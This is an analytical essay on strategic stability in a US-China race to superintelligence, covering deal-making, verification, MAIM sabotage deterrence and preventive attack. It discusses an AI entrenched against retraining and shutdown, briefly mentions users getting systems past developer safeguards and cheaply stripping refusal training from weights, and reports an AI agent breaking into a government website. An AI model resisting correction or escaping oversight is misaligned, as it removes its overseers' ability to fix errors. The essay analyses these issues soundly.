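In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree, while the outcome of the race is still uncertain, that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything.

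A guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources and a 20 percent chance of all of them give the same expected share, but most people would value their first fifth much more than their last. Suppose a state values resources by their square root, so that having everything is worth 1. The guaranteed share is then worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. A favourite with an 80 percent chance of winning also gains from a split, though less, since a guaranteed 80 percent is worth 0.89 and the gamble 0.8. A split can work even if the two sides disagree somewhat about the odds. If America thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning and China thought its own chance was 40 percent, both would still prefer a split of 83 to 17 over the gamble.

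The favourite gains less from a deal to share as it becomes more certain of winning, and once it has won, it has no reason to share. America's large lead in computing power may already have made it less interested in such a deal than it would have been a few years ago. A government that cared more about being first than about how much it had might reject the deal at any stage.

Signing a treaty early makes both sides willing to agree, but it does nothing to stop the winner from ignoring the treaty later, even if everyone can verify that it was signed. An early treaty is useful mainly because both sides are still strong enough to insist on inspections or physical safeguards.

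An agreement based on such a promise could do harm if it required one side to disarm. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. If China stopped developing advanced AI in return for an American guarantee, it would similarly give up much of its ability to hold America to the guarantee.

### AI that refuses to attack other states

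Davidson, writing for Forethought, proposes that the leader build the promise into the superintelligence. The system would help the United States grow rich but would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. He means this to reassure America's allies, but the same safeguard could reassure China. Delaney considers a version in which the system must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must also block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule.

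Developers already publish documents, known as model specifications, that describe how they want their systems to behave. A company could quickly add a rule about sovereignty to its specification. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if the rule was easy to get round, since the United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter. But a specification only states what the developer intends, and training doesn't reliably make today's systems follow it. Users often persuade these systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. The American government could also order a company to change its specification. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in less than a day.

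The rule would be binding only if it could survive everything the United States might do to remove it. Davidson's list includes retraining the system, turning it off, building a more powerful one, changing the law and sending the army to destroy the data centres. An AI could withstand all of this only if it permanently held much of the country's political and military power. He accepts that handing over this power might seem insane to Americans. More realistically, he expects control to pass gradually to such an AI, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take it back.

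This proposal conflicts with another precaution, ensuring that people can correct an AI system that turns out to have the wrong goals. If nobody can remove the rule about sovereignty, it may also be impossible to fix a mistake in the system. Someone could also use the same technique to make a much worse rule permanent.

Refusing to attack would not be enough if the system still helped invent things that soldiers could use without it. An AI that designed better sensors for fishing boats might also make it easier to find submarines. Patell and Guest point out that a rule broad enough to prevent this could also stop the system from doing a lot of valuable research, which would make the rule harder for the leader to accept.

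Designers could put similar limits on weapons. An active shield, an idea from the 1980s, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, so some kinds of lock work. But those locks restrain individual officers, not the government that owns the weapons.

The optimistic case for Davidson's proposal is that America would give up very little. It could still become as rich as it liked and keep itself safe, and other countries would have less reason to threaten its data centres. Davidson suggests that the AI's builders could also train it to guarantee these countries equal access to frontier AI, which might keep them from falling far behind economically.

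### Who could inspect the system

Other governments would have to know that the leader had really built such a system. According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they knew about would not help with an attack, and that there were no powerful systems they didn't know about.

Methods for testing a known system are still at an early stage. Inspectors would probably want to see how the system was trained, but the leader would not want to show them, because the same information could help a rival build its own. Even a thorough inspection could soon be out of date, because anyone with a copy of the weights can cheaply remove much of the training that makes present systems refuse requests. Inspectors would need a way to check that nobody had done this since their last visit.

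To rule out secret systems, other states might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the leader's territory. One proposal is to build controls into the chips so that the hardware would enforce agreed limits and other states could verify this. Its designers think the technology might take several years to develop, which may be too long if an intelligence explosion comes soon.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that verified specifications would make treaties easier to negotiate, because governments would know how another country's AI would behave in almost any situation. Davidson is less hopeful about verification, because a rival would have to be sure that people and other AI systems could never overpower the AI protecting that rival. He compares this to working out "who would win this civil war".

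China has enough expertise to carry out some of these inspections, but most smaller states don't and would have to trust someone else's inspectors. The United States would also have to become much more open. It wants to review new models before even Britain can test them, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors study how they were trained.

### Sharing control of the hardware

Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to do something similar by letting their rivals gain some too. A leader in AI could share its models or give other countries some control over the computers that ran them.

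Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many AI chips in a country it had little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, as they already use distant data centres. If America attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Davidson mentions a more drastic arrangement, under which allies could destroy data centres inside the United States if it broke an agreement to share its AI. He also mentions putting data centres where other states could easily attack them, such as in space.

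These arrangements are much easier to verify than the goals of an AI system. The host can count the chips in the building and check that it can switch them off. It doesn't need to understand what the chips are computing, and it can keep watching them after the treaty comes into force.

The leader could undo the arrangement by building enough computing power elsewhere. If it kept half its computing power abroad and then doubled its total every year by adding chips only at home, the foreign share would fall to about 6 percent after three years. To maintain the arrangement, the leader would have to keep adding chips abroad, and it could stop once it felt strong enough. A leader with overwhelming military power might also take the chips back by force. It would have to seize them while attacking its rival, before the host could destroy them, which would make both attacks harder.

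A host might be afraid to disable America's data centres, especially if its own economy ran on the leader's AI. A bolder host could threaten to disable them over a dispute unrelated to the original promise. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and they doubt that it clearly should. If the chance of being attacked rose enough, though, a limited version of the arrangement might seem reasonable in exchange for safety.

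### Whether a dominant state would want to subdue anyone

A promise would matter much less if a dominant state had little to gain from breaking it. As Delaney notes, America might lose more than it gained by subduing China, even if it was certain to win. Davidson adds that seizing control of other nations isn't an important American goal. Patell and Guest think a dominant America would have some reason to prefer being admired as a source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, though probably not enough to make its promises believable.

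A rival may wait even if it isn't certain that the leader will show restraint. In the model, a rival facing a war cost of 1 would wait if it saw a 45 percent chance that the leader would leave it half the stakes, whether because of a promise or because the leader had other priorities.

Subduing other states would become easier as the leader's advantage grew, and the leader could get a lot of what it wanted without conquering anyone. If the United States led, it might back Taiwan's independence, support opponents of the Communist Party or demand better terms of trade, and expect China to give way each time. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes tried to change governments it thought were challenging its core interests. China's rulers could reasonably fear such interference even if they were sure no American soldier would ever land in China.

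Other countries would have to predict the behaviour of American leaders who were not yet in power. An advantage lasting 20 years would span five presidential terms. A promise of restraint would therefore be most reassuring to countries that have few serious quarrels with America, such as its allies. It would reassure China much less, and China is better placed than most to act on its fears.

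## How expectation alone can change what states do

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI projects can't know what they will produce, so it has to act on its own estimate. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller separates strategic reality (what a technology can do and how soon) from strategic perception (what leaders believe about it), and argues that perception matters more for peace.

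China's leaders might order an unjustified attack if they wrongly believed that an American company was months away from a system that could disarm their country. If they dismissed a system that really could do so, there would be no crisis, and China would lose its position without trying to protect it.

Mueller points out that fear of falling behind leads to war only if leaders also decide that an attack is worth the risks, and they usually decide that it isn't. China's leaders might be content to let America develop advanced AI first because they expected to copy it and put it to better use. An attack would then interrupt research they hoped to steal. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

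The belief that the first state to succeed will stay ahead is the one most likely to cause trouble. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". In his earlier chapter, Mueller advised a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AI could do for its armed forces. He doubted that the American government could do much to calm expectations, because AI companies influence them more and make large claims to attract investment.

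*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's current term for all AI. Rendall and colleagues quote an earlier version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Imminence without a test explosion

Mueller notes that striking first may be legal when an enemy is about to attack, but usually isn't when the danger is more distant. Other states can often see the preparations for an imminent attack. The distinction is hard to apply to superintelligence, because the leading developer could acquire it without preparing to attack anyone.

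A state that builds nuclear weapons usually tests one, and other countries can detect the explosion. AI has no equivalent event for other countries to detect. A company might finish training a system in an ordinary-looking data centre, and even its own staff might need weeks to find out what the system could do.

For a rival state, superintelligence is best described as imminent when the state has barely enough time left to stop the leader. This depends on how long the rival needs to prepare as well as on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose a government thinks the leader will become unstoppable between 6 and 30 months from now, with every date equally likely, and that sabotage would take 6 months to prepare. If it waits a year to start preparing, it will be ready in month 18, which is its average estimate of when the leader becomes unstoppable, and it will have a 50 percent chance of being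 too late. Even a three-month delay carries a 12.5 percent risk.

A cautious government would start preparing long before it thought superintelligence was close. If the state closest to building it noticed the preparations, it might reasonably take them for a threat.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection, warns of a "preemptive war" to stop a state from acquiring AI that others consider intolerable. Most such wars would be preventive rather than preemptive, since the target need not be about to attack anyone. But Brundage thinks a government could feel an overwhelming need to strike, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. That government might have only weeks left to act, or might only believe so.

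### What outsiders can see

Brundage expects governments to know a fair amount about each other's computing power, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. They would know much less about what the computers were doing:

| What outsiders can observe | What they can infer | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and electricity use | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Whether it is training a new system or serving customers |
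| Chip purchases | How fast that computing power will grow | Who controls the chips, since a company can use a data centre in another country |
| Model releases | The least that a developer can do | How much better its unreleased models are |
| Company statements | What the company wants investors, customers or officials to believe | Whether the claims are true |

Algorithms are the hardest part to observe. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect commercial competition to keep most breakthroughs public, but add that a state could use its open commercial industry to disguise military work.

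Even ambiguous evidence can greatly change a government's estimate of a threat. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and then learns that the rival's best company has stopped releasing its strongest models. The company would do this 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. In the second case, it might be worried about criminals misusing the models. The government should raise its estimate to about 17 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 46 percent.

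In the bargaining model used earlier for a leader's promises, a rival with that estimate would attack if doing so meant losing less than about 6 percent of everything at stake. War would mean losing far more than that, but secret sabotage might not. The rival could reason correctly and still attack over an alarm that was probably false.

Two signs are rarely independent. A company that feared spies might both withhold its models and move its researchers into a guarded building. An intelligence analyst who counted these as separate warnings would become far too confident.

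### Whether a slow approach is more dangerous than a fast one

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more dangerous than its arrival. She expects AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, with increasingly capable systems appearing before then. Governments would spend those years unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions, and of what would provoke them. Kreps draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which a state that tries to protect itself frightens other states that can't tell whether its new weapons are defensive. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when they were deeply uncertain about each other.

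Kreps concludes that developing AGI quickly would be safer, as long as other states could follow its progress. She also hopes governments would use AGI to predict how a rival would react to, say, a blockade, and so avoid wars neither side wanted.

Better information would prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding, but it would do much less to solve a commitment problem. Clear evidence that the leader was about to succeed might prompt an attack by a rival that had held back because it was unsure. Uncertainty can also restrain the leader. Vaynman and Volpe expect a state to be less tempted to exploit a lead if it doesn't know how large the lead is or how long it will last.

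Kreps's solution also depends on openness, and she admits that a state disclosing its progress could lose out to one that didn't. She suggests that governments could start with limited steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use.

Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will be better and cheaper than people at almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer, which would leave little of Kreps's ambiguous period. The Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and building contacts between their armed forces, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

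Haste also makes accidents more likely. In 2025 Brundage noted that companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He also expects competition to push armies to automate more of their decisions. Automated systems on both sides could then escalate a fight before anyone understands what is happening, a scenario called a "flash war" after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

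A slow and visible approach to superintelligence would give other states the most time to copy the leader, bargain with it or improve their defences, and less reason to strike. As Kreps points out, they would also have more years in which to misread something, but they would have more chances to correct the mistake.

If superintelligence approached quickly and visibly, other states would have the strongest reason to act, because they could see that they were about to lose. They would have very little time to negotiate. If the lead became decisive within a few weeks, they might not have time to attack either, unless they already had sabotage or missiles ready. The most dangerous pace is probably one that gives states enough time to attack but too little to agree on a treaty.

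If a state approached superintelligence in secret, its rivals would have no reason to act until they found out, so it might hope to win without a fight. If they found out late, they would have to decide quickly, while wondering what else they had missed. Secrecy could also frighten governments when there was nothing to find, because if they knew a rival could hide such a project, they could never be sure it wasn't hiding one.

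### What governments have said

When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, most of the warnings concerned dangers to every country. Yoshua Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named misuse and loss of control as the main risks. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, came closest to the argument about states that are not building superintelligence. He considered the biggest risk to be unequal access to powerful AI, including between a few countries and the rest of the world, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

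The governments mostly disagreed about regulation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger rules and cross-border cooperation. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) describes these four positions but does not mention a Russian or Indian one.

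China and the United States had already been discussing AI directly. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" between their negotiators shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

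According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Trump and Xi simply agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so the name reveals little about what either government expects. The incident channel is more useful. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas the US and China have agreed on a way to warn each other before a comparable crisis.

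In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These measures might reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but they wouldn't stop a winner from using its advantage.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If both countries kept to it, a flash war would be less likely. Frudd reports that Putin also met both leaders on that trip, but Bessent attributed the agreement only to Trump and Xi.

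### What their spending and plans suggest

Governments' actions are better evidence of what they believe than their speeches. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the race, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Restricting chips costs American companies sales, so Washington evidently cares about its lead. But it might do the same if it saw AI as an important but ordinary military technology rather than a path to superintelligence. The Pentagon's September plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones also fits either view.

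The US government spends very little on understanding the most advanced AI systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of about $10 million, which the historian Niall Ferguson compares unfavourably with the pay of a single senior researcher at a top laboratory. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would probably spend more, though it might also think it could leave the race to private companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) says investment in AI could reach $9 trillion over five years.

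Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under an American licence. Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own. If Beijing expected the race to end within a year or two, it would have good reason to buy every chip it could. The low orders suggest that it expects a longer competition, though it may just distrust a supply that Washington could cut off. Bessent also has an interest in portraying China as far behind.

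At least one middle power has considered the danger. In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a one-day exercise for about 30 people, including intelligence officials. One of its five scenarios for 2030, "Hyperpower", has a single controllable superintelligence and a risk of global tyranny. Another has at least two controllable superintelligences and a risk of AI-driven "hyperwar". In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to prepare for the possibility that somebody will build such a system within five years.

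This is weak evidence that Canada's government expects any of these scenarios, because the organisers chose them to reveal neglected risks, whether or not they were likely. The report also does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant.

### The awareness gap

Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is improving and how much it will matter, which would be the opposite mistake to a false alarm. His main example is a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on buying advanced AI chips. The rule put India in the second tier and split European Union members between tiers, which threatened their joint projects. Leicht saw no meaningful public reaction and little attention from the countries' leaders. The Trump administration later dropped the rule, partly to allow a deal with the United Arab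 Emirates. Leicht thinks the Emirates were the only middle power that had understood what they had to offer, which was money for chips and energy to run them.

Leicht advises judging middle powers by what they build instead of by their AI strategies. The leading powers seem to plan five projects for every one that most middle powers announce. Many European officials said that visits from the heads of AI companies had made them more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. The companies' claims could therefore frighten a government in Beijing but reassure one in Brussels.

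Ignorance keeps a country calm for now, but it can make a later crisis worse. A government that missed its chance to bargain for chips and models might face failing industries and falling tax revenue, with little left to offer. Leicht fears that some would then try to slow AI down for everyone, perhaps by blocking exports that chipmakers need or even sabotaging data centres. He doubts that any single event will alert them to the danger, because their position will worsen only gradually.

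The American order that cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 may have been a partial exception. Britain and other allies complained immediately, but they could have been angry about losing a useful product without believing that superintelligence was coming.

### Why so little has happened yet

Most governments still seem to treat superintelligence as speculation, and none has publicly threatened war to prevent it. The American president has said publicly that whoever wins the race wins, and China has responded with talks. A sceptic could reasonably say that events so far contradict the argument.

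However, the argument implies instability only once governments believe its premises, so calm before then is weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be a government that clearly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon and could still do something about it, but chose to wait. China's behaviour in 2026 doesn't provide that evidence, because its leaders may not believe Trump, may expect to keep up, or may trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. They could also be preparing sabotage in secret.

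Governments have paid most attention to dangers they can already see. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June and read private files. Governments may see no comparable sign that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead until very late. They could therefore ignore the possibility for years and then become alarmed within weeks, when they would have the least time to check whether they were right.

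## Preventive attack and deterrence between major powers

A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might try to prevent it by force. Strategists disagree about whether any major power would risk such an attack and whether the threat of one could keep the peace.

### Preventive and pre-emptive action

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. If China destroyed an American data centre, the attack would be preventive if China expected to be at America's mercy in two years, and pre-emptive if it thought the AI inside was about to disable its missiles.

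In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller defines preventive attack to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as military strikes, but not the normal tools of peaceful competition. By this definition, American limits on chip sales to China are not preventive attacks, although they also slow a rival down.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls the sabotage of AI projects "preemption", even though the target might have no plans to attack anyone. It argues that a state could reasonably consider a rival's pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war. On that view, sabotage would be self-defence, but the victim would probably see it as an unprovoked attack on a company's computers.

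A leader that already had advanced AI might also attack a follower's data centres to stay ahead. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its enemy.

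### MAIM as a prediction and as a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for sole possession of superintelligence, and they propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think a rival's failure would be as frightening as its success, because it could lose control of the system and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. The sabotage could range from secretly interfering with a model's training to physically attacking data centres. Since every state's projects would be vulnerable, no state would dare to make such a bid.

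They also recommend making deterrence more stable. Governments would discuss which AI projects they could not tolerate, and agree on the steps of escalation so that a minor act of sabotage could serve as a warning. They would let each other check what their data centres were doing, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspected a bid for dominance.

The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad. Someone who expects China to sabotage American projects might want the United States to prevent it by burying its data centres and threatening retaliation. Others might think sabotage unlikely but wish it were likelier, because fear of it could slow a dangerous race. According to Delaney, a government that wanted sabotage to be likelier could build its data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It could also forgo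 the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and stop it without missiles.

To judge the recommendation, Delaney compares a war that begins with sabotage, a joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Suppose an American-led future is worth 100 if people keep control of AI, a future shared with China is worth 90, a future after nuclear war is worth 10, and losing control is worth nothing. If people have a 50 percent chance of keeping control in a race and an 80 percent chance in a slowdown, the race is worth 50 and the slowdown 72. Threats of sabotage are then worthwhile if the chance that they cause a war instead of a slowdown is below 35 percent. But if the chance of keeping control in a race is 70 percent, the highest acceptable chance of war falls to 3 percent. Two advisers who agree about how China would behave could therefore disagree about whether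 to encourage these threats, because they differ on how likely people are to keep control in a race.

### A threat that comes before the feared event

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack. A state that relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to act on a forecast, before its rival builds superintelligence, because a rival that already had it might be impossible to stop.

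Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM has them:

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch clearly crosses a line | AI improves gradually, with no agreed line |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A state might hide a project, or how capable its AI is |
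| The victim knows who attacked | The victim might not be able to trace the attack |
| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Nobody knows whether it could |
| Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Sabotage might fail, or the owner might rebuild |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI might escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Most governments don't yet think in these terms |

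Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that because the sabotage is pre-emptive, a state doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack. The victim also doesn't have to know who was responsible, since the risk of losing an expensive project might deter it anyway. This answers the objections about retaliation and tracing attacks well, but not those about clear lines, visibility or the chance of success, which matter even more to a state that has to act first.

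Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War from turning nuclear. Each superpower knew it could not destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both would always have to be ready to strike first.

Another objection is that the threatened punishment may be too small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that stops its AI programme out of fear loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, agrees that sabotage would do too little harm to deter a determined state.

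Suppose that winning is worth ten times what the project costs, and that successful sabotage wastes the whole cost. If a state gains nothing by stopping, racing is the better choice as long as it has more than a 9 percent chance of escaping sabotage. Now suppose its rival would agree to stop as well, and that this is worth half as much as winning. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance of escape is above 55 percent, so in this example the offer of a deal discourages racing much more than the threat of sabotage does.

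Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of attack can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. A state that raced anyway would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused to negotiate after several warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence could lead to cooperation, because governments are unlikely to accept inspections unless forced to.

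### How likely Delaney thinks it is

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered. If it did, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage or force to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives the United States about a 60 percent chance of backing down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold.

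There are arguments on both sides of each estimate. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might be working on something else when the breakthrough comes. It might also fear retaliation or expect to catch up. American voters probably care much less about dominating China than about avoiding a nuclear war, but giving way could make the United States look weak. Washington might also think China was bluffing, since China has not acted on many of its past "final warnings".

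On Delaney's figures, the remaining 75 percent includes a 30 percent chance that China doesn't expect to be disempowered and a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to act or to cause enough delay. That leaves a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. This conflict might be a limited exchange of sabotage or a war between nuclear powers, so it is arguably more important than the 25 percent.

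The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the total to 15 percent, and raising each by ten increases it to 39 percent. Few people could estimate such probabilities to within ten points.

The premises also affect each other. Delaney calls them "largely independent", but he acknowledges that China would be less likely to act if it expected a fierce response. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to keep that in mind while estimating. Suppose Washington is equally likely to be cautious or determined, and China can tell which. If Washington is cautious, China acts 90 percent of the time and the United States backs down 90 percent of the time. If Washington is determined, both figures are 30 percent. Both average 60 percent, as in Delaney's estimate. But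 China acts mostly when Washington is cautious, so once it has acted, the chance that the United States backs down is 75 percent. This raises the overall probability from 25 to 32 percent.

A threat could also work without being carried out. If American leaders were sure that racing would lead China to attack and that they would then back down, they might never race. Deterrence would have worked even though the premise that China attacks was false. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises leaves out this outcome.

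### Unclear lines and hidden projects

A leader could approach superintelligence in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack, such as adding a few more chips or training a slightly larger model. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when many AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They think rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting such a process.

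A company's move from human to fully automated research is likely to be gradual. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026. A rival state that planned to act once research was fully automated would have to decide whether 90 percent automation, with a few people approving the results, was close enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

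The cyberattack example also counts against MAIM. If fear of American nuclear weapons keeps other countries from attacking the power grid, it may keep them from attacking data centres too, and the threat of sabotage would then do less to deter racing. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, as a reason to doubt that China would dare to attack.

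Even a clear line would be useless if a state crossed it too quickly for anyone to respond. Abecassis suggests that automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections say it would take months to years, and that governments could use inspections to agree on an earlier line. A few months would probably be enough for sabotage already prepared, but would leave very little time for one government to warn another, wait for an answer and try a milder step first.

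Deterrence also requires rivals to be able to see each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Wildeford and Delaney add that a leader might put its computers underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres would be hard to bury because of their size and the heat they give off. They also think the laboratories' security is so poor that capable governments can already see inside.

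Critics and supporters also disagree about how much an attacker would have to destroy. Mazarr says that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced work depends on a few expensive sites and a fragile supply of chips. Both could be right, since destroying a country's AI industry is much harder than interrupting its most advanced project. But if several companies were close to the same breakthrough, as in the United States in 2026, interrupting one might only let another take the lead.

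Attacks might also only delay the leader, because companies can rebuild data centres or train their models elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, since they only hope to hold off a dangerous race for some years while governments build a better system of verification. A delay would help China much more than Russia. If China were seven months behind the leader, a six-month delay would let it almost catch up. Russia, which has no comparable AI industry, would have to keep sabotaging the leader indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it could neither steal the leader's models nor disrupt the leader's work.

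Hendrycks and Khoja also complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is partly fair, because China could misread American progress even if MAIM had never been proposed. But a public doctrine can make such mistakes more dangerous by encouraging governments to prepare attacks and treat them as legitimate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja overstate the danger of escalation when they say it is unavoidable between rational states without cooperation, since a rational state might prefer an uncertain future to a war today.

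### The reasons for racing are reasons to expect war

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually stress how decisive an advantage it would give the winner. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage also gives a rival about to lose the race more reason to fight, which makes it more dangerous for a state to be seen pursuing superintelligence.

This argument assumes that both sides believe superintelligence would give the winner a large advantage. An American supporter of racing could say that China doesn't yet take superintelligence seriously enough to start a war, so the United States should hurry before that changes. That plan depends on China staying unconvinced while Americans spend enormous sums and their president talks about winning. It could fail suddenly and late in the race, when the United States would have the most to lose.

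Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think governments could verify it, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stay largely separate from the economy. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, are much more pessimistic about arms control for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are so intertwined that inspections able to catch cheating would also expose military and commercial secrets. The evidence from 2026 favours Vaynman and Volpe, since the companies closest to superintelligence sold their models to banks and software developers and used much the same models to improve the next ones.

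Rendall and colleagues doubt that fear of superintelligence will lead to preventive war, but they don't rule it out. Politicians who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looked as harmless as a company training software.

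However, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and began with a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet Union time to back down. A government worried about a rival's software might have neither clear evidence nor an equally limited first step.

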